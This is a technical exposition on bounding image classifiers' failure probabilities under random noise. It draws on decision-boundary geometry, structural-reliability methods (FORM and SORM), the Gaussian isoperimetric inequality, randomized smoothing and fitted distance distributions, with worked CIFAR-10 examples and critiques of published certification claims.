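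Suppose a ball of radius R lies inside the compliant set and touches the boundary at p, the boundary point nearest to x. The ball then gives an upper bound on the failure probability.

1. Every failure lies outside this ball.
2. If the noise moves the input sideways by a distance w, the surface of the ball is closer than the flat plane would be, by about w²/(2R).
3. With many dimensions, w² is nearly always close to its average, σ²(d − 1).

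The failure probability is therefore at most about

Φ(−(r − σ²(d − 1)/(2R))/σ).

In the CIFAR-10 example, σ²(d − 1) is 30.7. A radius of curvature of 307 shortens the distance of 0.5 by 0.05, which raises the bound from 3 in 10 million to 3.4 in a million. A radius of 31 shortens the distance to almost zero, which raises the bound to about one half. That radius is about sixty times the original distance r = 0.5, so the boundary looks almost flat near p, but the noise moves the input sideways by eleven times r, far enough for the curvature to matter.

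No realistic compliant set contains a whole ball of radius 307, since all possible CIFAR-10 images lie within 55.4 of one another. But only the part of the ball that the noise is likely to reach matters. Noise longer than 5.9 has a probability of about 3 in 10 million, so we can add that probability to the bound and ignore everything farther than 5.9 from x.

### The √d factor and the experiments behind it

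Fawzi and colleagues study how far one has to move from x in a random direction before the label changes. In d dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of only about 1/√d along n, so reaching a flat boundary at distance r takes a move of about √d × r. For r = 0.5 and d = 3,072, that is 27.7, five times the length of the noise. This ratio equals the r/σ in the half-space value.

Their theorem extends this to curved boundaries, but on a severe condition. For a single random direction, it requires

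r × curvature ≤ 0.2/(ζd),

where ζ depends on how often the user lets the result fail. If the user accepts exceptions up to 20% of the time, ζ is about 1,090, and for the CIFAR-10 example every ball must have a radius of more than eight million. The theorem is also loose in the tail. For noise of length 5.54 and a flat boundary 0.5 away, the constants in the proof limit the chance of crossing to e⁻⁹, about 1 in 8,000, when the exact value is below one in a million. Its purpose is to explain why networks tolerate typical random noise so much better than adversarial changes, and it does that well. It is a poor tool for certifying rare failures.

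Fawzi and colleagues tested noise that is partly random and partly adversarial. They picked a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space and searched it for the shortest change that altered the label. The theory predicts that this change is √(d/m) times as long as the shortest change overall, which is a factor of 10 when m = d/100. The measured factor averaged between 10.4 and 11.0 over 1,000 images for each of four networks, including VGG-19, a 19-layer ImageNet classifier. These results are close to the prediction, but the smallest subspace in the published comparison had d/100 dimensions, so the comparison does not cover a single random direction.

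They also plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries, which looked nearly flat except where the boundaries of two classes met. They did not try to compute the curvature itself, because it is hard to approximate in high dimensions.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaces the curvature condition with one that is easier to turn into a probability. The new condition uses two planes parallel to the boundary at p, one at distance (1 − γ)r from x and the other at (1 + γ)r. The boundary is locally approximately flat if, within a distance η of x, every point on x's side of the nearer plane keeps the original label and every point beyond the farther plane gets a different one.

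The first half of that condition gives an upper bound directly. A failure requires the noise either to pass the first plane or to leave the neighbourhood, so

P(failure) ≤ Φ(−(1 − γ)r/σ) + P(σ‖Z‖ ≥ η).

With γ = 0.1 and η = 5.9, the CIFAR-10 example gives 3.4 + 0.3 = 3.7 in a million. This requires the boundary to be flat to within a tenth of r over a neighbourhood twelve times as wide as r. Proving this flatness for a trained network would establish the small failure probability.

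Their results also cover noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. For a flat boundary, only the standard deviation along n matters, and it replaces σ in the half-space value. Noise confined to pixels that a linear classifier ignores therefore never causes a failure, however strong it is.

Franceschi and colleagues tested their predictions on VGG-19 by finding the amount of noise at which 1.5% of noisy copies of an image changed label. Their estimate used a constant, about 0.72, taken unchanged from a linear classifier of handwritten digits. It was accurate on 200 images for several kinds of uniform noise. In a second test, on 30,000 images, they added Gaussian noise only to bright pixels and looked for the noise level that gave a 15% failure rate. The ratio of noise size to boundary distance was mostly between ½√d and 2√d, as predicted, but some images with many white pixels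 tolerated more noise than the upper limit.

The failure rates used in these tests limit their value for safety purposes. On a flat boundary, a rate of 1.5% corresponds to about 2.2 standard deviations, and a rate of 3 in 10 million corresponds to five standard deviations. A small pocket of failures with a probability of one in 100,000 would not have changed the results. Also, r was measured for VGG-19 with DeepFool, which tends to overstate it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that boundaries are roughly flat for typical noise, but they provide little evidence about the far tail.

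### Structural engineers use the same calculation

Engineers estimate the chance that a bridge or a slope fails when its loads and strengths are uncertain. Since the 1970s they have often done this with the first-order reliability method, usually shortened to FORM:

1. Express the uncertain quantities in terms of independent standard normal variables, so that the average case is at the origin.
2. Write a function of those variables that is positive when the structure is safe and negative when it fails.
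3. Find the point nearest to the origin at which the function is zero. This is the design point.
4. Call its distance from the origin β, the reliability index.
5. Estimate the failure probability as Φ(−β).

For a classifier under Gaussian noise, the standard normal variables are the entries of Z, the function is the score margin at x + σZ, and β is r/σ. FORM then gives the half-space value. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) explains that the design point is also the most likely failure point, because the standard normal density is the same in every direction and falls with distance from the origin.

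The first step matters when the noise is uneven. In the earlier two-class example, the boundary was 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5 and the input was (1, 3), which gives a score margin of 10. If the noise has standard deviation 1 in x₁ but only 0.1 in x₂, the margin's standard deviation is √(9 × 1 + 16 × 0.01), or about 3.03, so β is 3.30 and the failure probability is 0.05%. The design point is (−2.28, 2.96), far from (−0.2, 1.4), the boundary point nearest to the input in ordinary distance. Reaching that nearest point would take a change of 1.6 in x₂, which is sixteen standard deviations and practically never happens.

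Engineers also had a similar confusion between score margins and distances. According to *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012), Cornell's 1969 index divided the average safety margin by its standard deviation, and Hasofer and Lind replaced it in 1974 with the distance to the failure surface. Breitung, in *Is it time to adjust the sails?*, credits their index with no longer depending on how the engineer writes the function that defines this surface. Two functions that are zero at the same points give the same index.

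FORM is popular partly because it needs little computation. In *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025), a program written by ChatGPT found a design point with β = 2.74 after six iterations, which gives a failure probability of 0.31%. FORM can also work in fairly high dimensions. Robjanghvad and Youwai (2026), in *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator*, describe the soil in a slope with 200 standard normal variables. FORM agreed with direct simulation and two other methods down to failure probabilities of about one in 1,000. A linear approximation to the logarithm of the slope's safety factor also predicted the failure probability as well as their neural network did, which suggests that the failure surface was close to flat. That would explain why FORM did so well.

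Researchers have since applied these methods to neural networks. In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) express a classifier's failure in terms of standard normal variables and estimate its probability by sampling. They first test their samplers on a flat boundary, where the failure probability is exactly Φ(−β). In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) use adversarial attacks to direct the sampling towards likely failures and compare the results with FORM on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the attacks and cannot handle images as large as those in ImageNet.

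### The second-order correction

The second-order reliability method, SORM, replaces the flat plane with a parabola-shaped surface that bends as the boundary does at the design point. In standard normal units, the boundary is then at height

β + ½(κ₁v₁² + κ₂v₂² + …),

where the v's are the d − 1 sideways coordinates and the κ's are the curvatures along them. A positive κ means that the boundary bends away from the input. A negative κ means that it bends around the input.

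For large β, averaging over the sideways noise multiplies the first-order estimate by one factor per direction:

P(failure) ≈ Φ(−β) × (1 + βκ₁)^(−½) × (1 + βκ₂)^(−½) × …

Breitung derived this kind of approximation in 1984 (*Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment*, 2021). Positive curvature lowers the estimate and negative curvature raises it, consistent with the two convexity results. Some texts use the opposite sign convention and write 1 − βκ. In the original input units, βκ is r divided by the radius of curvature, with the same sign as κ, so the correction does not depend on σ.

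The formula works well in two dimensions and can go badly wrong in 3,072. Suppose the compliant set is a ball of radius R whose surface is 0.5 from the input. Every curvature is then negative, and each factor is (1 − 0.5/R)^(−½). With R = 31 one such factor is 1.008, a change of less than 1%. With 3,071 of them, the product is about 70 billion. For σ = 0.1 the estimates compare as follows:

| Radius R | True failure probability | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate |
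|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.29 in a million | 0.29 in a million | 0.29 in a million |
| 307 | 3.4 in a million | 0.29 in a million | 3.5 in a million |
| 100 | 0.027% | 0.00003% | 0.063% |
| 31 | about 50% | 0.00003% | 20,000 |

The last entry, twenty thousand, is impossible for a probability. The formula assumes that β is large compared with the effect of all the sideways noise, and five standard deviations is not large enough when 3,071 directions each contribute a little. Computing the probability for the parabola-shaped surface itself avoids this error. *Quadratic Forms in Gaussian Random Variables Theoretical Results and Applications* (2026) describes this approach, in which the failure probability is the chance that a quadratic function of Gaussian variables is negative. With R = 31, it gives about 48%, close to the true value.

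SORM has a more basic difficulty with ReLU networks, because it requires second derivatives. *Adaptive Importance Sampling based Neural Network framework for Reliability and Sensitivity Prediction* (Mathew, Prajith and colleagues, 2020) lists this requirement as one of SORM's major drawbacks. A ReLU network is linear on each piece, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and the boundary bends only at the kinks between pieces. Software that differentiates the network will miss this bending and report no curvature, so the correction will be exactly 1.

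### Why neither method gives a guarantee

Both methods describe the boundary near only one point, so they can miss failures elsewhere. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) includes a two-variable example in which the safe region lies under a parabola, with two design points at distances of about 2.91 and 3.09. Using only the nearer point gives an estimated failure probability of 0.18%. Combining the two gives 0.282%, while a simulation with 100 million samples gave 0.302%. The combined estimate must be too low because the safe region is convex and therefore lies inside both tangent planes.

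That example is mild, since the second point was easy to find. Breitung argues that a correct approximation requires all the nearest points of the failure surface, and that these are hard to find. He gives a case with two failure regions, at distances 5 and 6 from the origin by his formulas. Subset simulation, a popular sampling method, moved towards the farther region and missed the nearer one. On first-order estimates, the resulting failure probability is about 290 times too low.

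For a network, we search for the design point with an adversarial attack, which may stop at a boundary point that is not the nearest. A certified lower bound on the distance avoids this error but does not tell us the shape of the boundary.

High dimension makes this harder to notice. Schueller, Pradlwarter and Koutsourelakis (2004), in *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions*, found that procedures that work well in low dimensions can become impractical in high ones. Alibrandi, Alani and Koh (2015), in *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis*, grant that FORM may work well in many high-dimensional engineering problems, but point out that it gives no measure of its own accuracy. Sampling the noise directly would provide a check, but confirming a failure probability of 3 in 10 million to within 10% would take about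 350 million runs of the network for a single image.

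## From the distances of many inputs to a failure rate

A single distance r does not determine the shape of E, so it rarely gives a useful bound for images. Distances from many inputs supply some of the missing information. If E closely surrounds an input, most random inputs drawn around that input will be in or very near E. When the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, a theorem from the 1970s uses their distances to give an upper bound on the failure rate, whatever the shape of E.

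### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Among all regions of the plane with the same area, a disc has the shortest perimeter and gains the least area when we add a border of fixed width. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is the corresponding result for probability. Among all sets that a Gaussian input lands in with the same probability, a half-space gains the least probability when we widen the set by a distance t in every direction.

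A single standard normal number is enough to see this. Each of the following sets has a probability of 5%:

| Set | Probability of landing in the set or within 1 of it |
|---|---|
| Numbers above 1.645 | 26% |
| Numbers above 1.96 or below −1.96 | 34% |
| Numbers between −0.063 and 0.063 | 71% |

Now let the inputs be Gaussian around some centre, with standard deviation σ in every direction. Let μ be the failure rate, and let q be the fraction of inputs that lie within t of E, including those inside it. If E were a half-space, q would be exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Since the half-space gains the least, every E satisfies

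q ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ).

Solving for μ gives the bound on the failure rate:

μ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − t/σ).

The inequality for q is the published theorem, and the bound on μ is a rearrangement of it. Neither depends on the number of dimensions.

If t is the median distance to E, then q is one half and the bound becomes Φ(−t/σ). This has the same form as the half-space value for a single input, except that t is now the median distance from randomly drawn inputs rather than the distance from their centre. The difference matters in the CIFAR-10 example, where E was everything outside a ball around the image. Nearly every draw lands inside E, so q and the bound are both practically 1.

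### What 100 distances add to a count

Suppose σ = 0.1 and we sample 100 inputs, each with a certified distance of at least 0.4. As with test runs that all pass, we solve (1 − q)¹⁰⁰ = 1% and get q = 4.5%. With 99% confidence, at most 4.5% of all inputs are less than 0.4 from E, so counting alone limits the failure rate to 4.5%.

Using the distances gives a much tighter bound. Since Φ⁻¹(0.045) is −1.695 and t/σ is 4, the failure rate is at most Φ(−5.695), or about 6 in a billion, with the same 99% confidence. Getting the same bound by counting would take about 750 million inputs without a failure.

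The result is very sensitive to the certified distance:

| Certified distance of all 100 inputs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (counting alone) | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.35% |
| 0.2 | 0.011% |
| 0.3 | 1.3 in a million |
| 0.4 | 6 in a billion |

The bound is just as sensitive to σ. If the true standard deviation is 0.2 instead of 0.1, a distance of 0.4 is only two standard deviations, and the bound rises to about 1 in 9,000.

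The distances must be certified, since overestimates would make q too small. This matters for the method in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, where Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) estimate what share of a region lies near the decision boundary by running a fast one-step attack on random points. They used this share to compare networks and found that the more accurate convolutional networks had smaller boundaries. They also found that the attack becomes much less effective far from the training data, where the gradients it follows can be zero. The method could therefore underestimate q and any failure rate derived from it.

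### Inputs that a generator produces

A generator can produce realistic photographs from Gaussian noise, even though photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution. It is a function g, usually a neural network, that turns a vector z of independent standard normal numbers into an input g(z). Suppose g has a Lipschitz constant L, so two noise vectors a distance s apart produce inputs at most Ls apart.

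1. Let E′ be the set of noise vectors that g turns into failures. Its probability is the failure rate μ.
2. If z lies within t/L of E′, then g(z) lies within t of E.
3. The fraction q of inputs within t of E is therefore at least the probability that z lies within t/L of E′.
4. By the isoperimetric inequality, that probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/L).

So the bound has the same form, with L in place of σ:

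μ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − t/L).

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses the inequality in the opposite direction, to bound how far inputs can be from any classifier's decision boundary. If no class makes up more than half of the inputs, at least 80% of them lie within 2L of a boundary.

The generator result also covers Gaussian inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. L is then the largest standard deviation in any direction, which can be far larger than that of a single pixel. Suppose CIFAR-10 images were Gaussian and their overall brightness varied with a standard deviation of 0.1. All 3,072 pixel values would rise and fall together, so the standard deviation along that direction would be 0.1 × √3072, or 5.5. A certified distance of 0.4 would then lower the bound only from 4.5% to 3.9%. The figure of 6 in a billion applies to copies of one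 image with independent noise added, and a varied population of photographs would need far larger distances to match it.

For real generators, L is hard to estimate. Fawzi and colleagues trained one that turns 100 normal numbers into CIFAR-10 images and estimated its smoothness from samples. Their limit implied that, for any classifier, a quarter of the images lie within 10% of the typical image length from the boundary. For the most robust network they tested, a quarter lay within 0.2%, a distance fifty times smaller. When they measured distances between noise vectors instead, so that the generator's smoothness played no part, the limit was only about four to six times the measured distance. They suspected that their smoothness estimate was too conservative for images. If the estimate of L is ten times too large, a t/L that should be 4 becomes 0.4, and the bound in the example rises from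 6 in a billion to 1.8%.

A single smooth generator is also a poor model of classes with nothing in between, such as trucks and frogs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, give each class its own generator and apply the inequality to each class separately. Rearranging their theorem in the same way gives a bound for each class, and the overall failure rate is at most the average of these bounds, weighted by class frequency. The theorem also allows the Lipschitz condition to fail for a fraction δ of noise vectors, which replaces q with q + δ in the bound for one class. With q = 4.5%, t/L = 4 and δ = 1%, the bound rises only from 6 to 11 in a billion.

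### One per cent of inputs in a separate cluster

Suppose 99% of a hospital's scans follow a Gaussian distribution with σ = 0.1 and lie far from E. The other 1% come from an old machine and form a cluster inside E, so the true failure rate is 1%.

A random sample of 100 scans misses the cluster with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. When it does, all 100 distances are at least 0.4, and the formula gives a failure rate of at most 6 in a billion, which is too low by a factor of more than a million. The 4.5% bound from counting alone still holds.

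The isoperimetric inequality does not apply here because of the empty gap between the cluster and the other scans. A Gaussian distribution has no such gaps. If 1% of Gaussian inputs were in E, at least 95% would lie within 0.4 of E, and 100 draws would almost certainly include at least one of these. So 100 long distances are strong evidence against a 1% failure rate only if we already know that the inputs are Gaussian.

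Testing whether the sampled inputs look Gaussian doesn't solve the problem, because the 100 scans that missed the cluster do come from a Gaussian distribution. A sample of 459 would include at least one scan from the cluster 99% of the time, but a cluster containing one scan in a million would take 4.6 million for the same chance. Ruling out clusters by sampling therefore takes about as many inputs as estimating the failure rate by counting.

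A generator could produce the cluster by jumping to it for 1% of noise vectors. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, δ would then have to be larger than 1%, because their condition concerns everything within a given radius of each noise vector. The isoperimetric inequality also applies to the exceptions to this condition. With a radius of 4, it implies that at least 94% of noise vectors lie outside the 1% region but close enough to it to break the condition, so δ is nearly 1.

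An approximately correct generator is not enough either. Fawzi and colleagues prove a version of their result for generators close to the true distribution in Wasserstein distance, the least average distance we would have to move the generated inputs to match the real ones. This closeness is enough for their result because they bound the average distance to the boundary, but it is not enough to bound the rate of rare failures. Moving 1% of inputs a distance of 5 changes the Wasserstein distance by at most 0.05, yet it can raise the failure rate from zero to 1%.

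### Distances and failure rates in real networks

In 2019, Ford and colleagues compared error rates under noise with distances to the nearest error, using networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which 1% of noisy copies received a wrong label. They also searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated steps along the gradient while staying within a fixed radius. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error should be 2.33σ away, because Φ(−2.33) is 1%.

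For most images, the distance to the nearest error was close to this prediction. The tests covered ordinary networks, networks trained on noisy images and, for CIFAR-10, one trained on attacked images (adversarial training). The results suggest that adversarial examples can be explained without a strange boundary, because a network that errs on 1% of noisy copies of an image should have an error at about the predicted distance.

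The exceptions matter more for bounding failures. The adversarially trained network departed most from the flat-boundary line. Its errors were farther away than its failure rate in noise implied, so applying Φ(−r/σ) to its distances would underestimate that rate. Part of the difference may come from the attack, which can overestimate distances. But training a network to have large distances may also make the flat-boundary formula unreliable for it.

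In a clearer example, a network for handwritten digits was more robust to small changes than an ordinarily trained network but failed more often in noise. Adversarial training had made it robust, apparently by teaching it to round each pixel towards black or white. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, it labelled 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. When the noise randomly corrupted a fifth of the pixels, it labelled 27.5% correctly, compared with 81.4%.

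One ImageNet photograph of a panda shows how a nearer region of E can be missed. With σ = 0.08, 0.1% of noisy copies were labeled "miniature poodle", which would put a flat boundary at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at a particular class found an error reasonably close to that distance, at 0.189. An attack free to choose any class found the label "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If that boundary were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would be labeled "indri".

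Ford and colleagues also tested the isoperimetric inequality. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, attacked every copy, and took the median distance to an error. The inequality caps the exact median at −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where μ is the failure rate in the same noise. All five networks came close to this limit, so the isoperimetric bound would be fairly tight for them if someone could certify the distances from noisy images.

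The inequality also provides an easy way to catch false claims of robustness. If a network's noisy inputs, with σ = 0.1, have a median distance of at least 0.3 to the nearest error, the failure rate in that noise is at most 0.13%. A claim of that median distance is therefore false if counting errors on noisy inputs gives a rate of 1%. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that had seemed to increase distances only because of gradient masking. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so testing in noise would have exposed the problem without any new attack.

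### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a problem whose input distribution is known exactly. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier predicts which sphere each input is on. Inputs are spread evenly over each sphere, so there are no hidden clusters.

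"Adversarial Spheres" describes a ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million test points, 10 million from each sphere. An attack that started from random points on the inner sphere and stayed on that sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. The closest pair among 10,000 random points on the same sphere was 1.25 apart.

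An isoperimetric inequality for spheres explains why both results can hold. In n dimensions, points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 behave much like Gaussian inputs with σ = 1/√n. For a given failure rate μ, the errors are farthest away on average when they form a single cap, and the average distance to an error is then approximately −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n. This maximum falls as n grows, even if μ stays the same. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the distances they measured were always close to this maximum.

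The result also lets us bound the failure rate from the average distance. With n = 500, an average distance of 0.18 is about four standard deviations, which limits the failure rate on the inner sphere to roughly 3 in 100,000. The 10 million points tested there without an error give a limit of about 1 in 2 million with 99% confidence. So even where the geometry is ideal, testing enough points can give a tighter limit than the distances do.

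A simpler network in the same experiments had a failure rate that was tiny but not zero. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, and the network classifies every input correctly only if the ellipsoid fits between the two spheres along all 500 axes. After training on a million points, the ellipsoid was wrong along more than 300 axes. But there were again no errors on 20 million test points, and the estimated failure rate was below one in a billion, because the mistakes along different axes cancel out for a typical input.

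### Randomized smoothing reads the geometry backwards

Randomized smoothing starts from a failure probability and derives a distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the method its best-known form in 2019. The method builds a new classifier from an existing network by adding Gaussian noise to the input many times, running the network on each noisy copy, and returning the most common label.

Suppose the network labels an input x as class A, except on a fraction p of noisy copies. If we move the centre of the noise from x to x + δ, how large can that fraction become? At any point, the ratio of the new noise density to the old one depends only on the point's position along the direction of δ, and the ratio increases in that direction. Of all the sets with probability p under the old noise, the one that gains most is therefore the half-space at the far end. Its new probability is

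Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖/σ).

While this is below one half, A is still the most common label. The smoothed classifier's answer therefore cannot change within the radius

R = −σΦ⁻¹(p).

A slightly tighter version gives the radius as R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is a lower bound on the share of copies labelled A and p_B is an upper bound on the share of the next most common label. With σ = 0.1 and p = 1%, the simpler formula gives a radius of 0.23. Ford and colleagues used that simpler formula to predict the distance to an ordinary network's nearest error. For the smoothed classifier, the formula is proven without assumptions about the boundary's shape or the distribution of inputs.

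In practice, we have to estimate p. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the label A, we can say with 99% confidence that p is below 4.6 in 100,000, which certifies a radius of 3.9σ. This is the largest radius that 100,000 runs can certify at that confidence. Stronger noise increases the radius but makes the network less accurate. When Ford and colleagues trained and tested networks on noisy CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 94.8% at σ = 0.025, 77.5% at σ = 0.15 and 62.2% at σ = 0.25.

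The radius R applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network may give the wrong label a tiny distance from x, or even at x itself, as long as few noisy copies are affected, so R is not a lower bound on the original network's boundary distance. However, we can use the formula for moving the centre to bound the original network's failure probability on noisy copies of untested inputs near x, given its measured failure probability on noisy copies of x. For σ = 0.1, if the network fails on 1% of noisy copies of x, it fails on at most 9.2% of noisy copies of any input within 0.1 of x.

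### Fitting a curve to measured distances

Another approach is to measure distances for a modest number of inputs, fit a standard curve to them, and use the curve to predict how many other inputs lie very close to the boundary. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues measure distances in the ℓ∞ norm and call the pattern of distances a network's robustness distribution.

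They measured this distribution for 12 ordinarily trained networks that classify handwritten digits. For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, leaving out any that the network misclassified. A complete verifier searched for each remaining image's distance among 200 possible values between 0.001 and 0.399, with a limit of one hour per query. The search method that used the fewest queries averaged about three and a half processor-hours per training image.

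The distributions contain information that a single robustness score leaves out. At a change of 0.012, one network was certified on 100% of its training images and another on 93%. At 0.04, the first was certified on 49% and the second on 66%. Someone who compared the networks only at 0.012 might choose the wrong one for a noisier setting.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the distance follows a bell curve. The distances for training and test images did not differ significantly either. Bosman and colleagues conclude that it should be possible to judge a network's robustness without testing a large number of inputs. However, the distances for most of the adversarially trained networks they tested, including ones for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, did not fit a log-normal curve. For the more complex networks, verification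 often required too much computation to give precise distances.

The fit is useful for describing typical images, but it does not bound the number of images very near the boundary. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test used to check the fit measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves, which show the share of distances below each value. With 100 distances and the usual 5% significance level, a curve fixed in advance passes if it is never more than about 14 percentage points from the data. A curve fitted to the same data passes even more easily. Rare failures involve differences of far less than one percentage point, which are too small for this test to detect.

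Suppose the distances follow a log-normal curve with half of them between 0.036 and 0.070. We could instead use a Weibull curve, another common choice for positive quantities, and match it to the same middle half. The two curves are never more than about 4 percentage points apart, so 100 distances would usually be consistent with both. Yet they disagree completely about the share of images within 0.005 of the boundary:

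| Curve | Share below 0.036 | Share below 0.070 | Share below 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 25% | 75% | 2 in a million |
| Weibull | 25% | 75% | 0.3% |

The choice of formula alone accounts for the more than thousandfold difference. Neither formula is guaranteed to be right near zero. A separate cluster of inputs could make both answers too low, as it did for the isoperimetric bound.

A log-normal curve also assigns no probability to a distance of exactly zero. It describes only images that the network labels correctly, so it cannot predict the ordinary error rate, which has to be counted separately. The 12 networks' accuracy on test images ranged from 75.7% to 99.6%.

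### Fitting a curve to scores under noise

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, fit a curve to the network's scores instead of its distances. Their method estimates the failure probability of one input under random changes of limited size:

1. Draw random changes, typically 1,000, and run the network on each changed input.
2. Record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong class.
3. Test whether these confidences follow a normal distribution. If they don't, apply a power transformation and test again.
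4. If the confidences pass, use the fitted normal curve to calculate how often they would exceed a chosen threshold. If they fail again, return no answer.

The robustness score counts a mistake only when the network's confidence in the wrong class reaches the threshold. In their example, the threshold was 0.6, and confidence in the leading wrong class averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059, which gave a score of 95.9%. But any wrong class with confidence above 0.5 is already the network's answer, so by the same fitted curve, the network mislabels at least 49% of the changed inputs.

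Before the transformation, fewer than 13% of CIFAR-10 test images passed the normality test. With it, the method returned an answer in 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the experiment. Passing the test on 1,000 samples does not prove that the distribution is normal, so Levy and Katz are wrong to argue that the test "guarantees the soundness" of the scores. If a pocket of failures has a probability of one in 100,000, there is a 99% chance that all 1,000 samples miss it. The sampled confidences can then fit a normal curve well, but the fitted tail contains no information about the pocket.

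*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a regulator set an acceptable failure probability and that developers use this method to certify their systems against it. Its example is an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion per operating hour, borrowed from aviation. As evidence for the method, the paper cites a comparison with exact calculations on small aircraft-advisory networks, where the method's estimates were within 1% of the true probabilities. In a test on text with typing errors, the method estimated 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%, even though the confidences in such tests often fail the normality test.

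These results are good for estimating common failures, but they don't show accuracy at the level the proposal needs. An error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling could miss a narrow region of failures, leading to false certification of an unsafe system. They also propose using Hoeffding's inequality, a distribution-free sampling bound, to control the error across images. This would require about 2 × 10¹⁸ images to reach a margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence.

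In related work on aircraft systems, Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, check each answer while the network is in use, without fitting a curve. Their tool makes 1,000 randomly changed copies of the input and counts how many keep the same label. An attacked image usually lies just across a boundary, so its label should change more often than a genuine image's. If the count is below a threshold, the tool passes the image to a person. They chose a threshold for each class from examples because they judged that modelling the distribution of attacked inputs was beyond current statistical tools.

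On CIFAR-10, performance varied widely between classes. With one of the two networks, the tool accepted 99% of genuine frogs and caught 99% of attacked images in the frog class. For cats, it caught 91% of attacked images but accepted only 51% of genuine ones, so a person would have to check about half of all genuine cats. Katz and colleagues report that the overall results do not meet aerospace certification standards. The frog test used only 452 attacked images. Even if the tool had caught all of them, we could conclude with 99% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 1% of such attacks.

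## When the premises fail: wrong boundaries, shifted inputs and adversaries

The bounds so far limit how often a disturbance changes a network's output. To conclude that the network will rarely give a wrong answer in use, we need four further premises:

1. The boundary that the network learned matches the one in the specification.
2. The norm measures the changes that actually occur.
3. The disturbance has the assumed distribution.
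4. Nobody chooses the input or the disturbance in order to cause a failure.

Measuring r more precisely does not test any of these premises. Most examples below assume a flat boundary, where Φ(−r/σ) is the exact probability of crossing, so any error comes from the premise under discussion.

### An input can lie deep inside a mislabelled region

A stable answer can still be wrong. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reliable learning in challenging environments* that even a network that gives every input the same answer passes a robustness certificate.

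Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, define robust error as the share of inputs for which some change of length ε or less leads to a wrong label. This equals the share that the network already mislabels plus the share that it labels correctly but that lies within ε of its decision boundary. In their example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates in strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips labels every unchanged input correctly but has a robust error of 100%. One that always answers "positive" mislabels half the inputs whether or not they are changed, so its robust error is 50%.

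A similar split for random noise takes one line. Let x be the original input and x′ the disturbed one. If the network's answer at x′ is wrong, either the output changed on the way from x to x′, or it stayed the same and was wrong for x′. So

P(wrong answer at x′) ≤ P(output changes) + P(the label given to x is wrong for x′).

Distance to the decision boundary bounds only the probability that the output changes between x and x′. Bounding the probability that the label given to x is wrong for x′ requires labelled data. Suppose distances limit the probability of a change to 3 in 10 million, and the label given to x is right for x′ in all of 10,000 labelled test cases. At 99% confidence, the probability that the label is wrong could still be as high as 0.046%, more than 1,500 times the limit on the probability of a change.

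Mistakes tend to lie nearer the boundary than correct answers. Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, estimated ℓ∞ distances for an 18-layer image classifier and found a median of 0.00089 for correctly labelled images and 0.00017 for mislabelled ones. Adversarial training raised both medians, to 0.0033 and 0.00049, but distance separated right from wrong no better than before. They then trained networks to keep mistakes close to the boundary. Catching 95% of the remaining mistakes by distance still meant rejecting 14% to 17% of correct answers on CIFAR-10 and 53% on ImageNet. An ordinary network's confidence score did better on ImageNet, rejecting 46% of correct answers.

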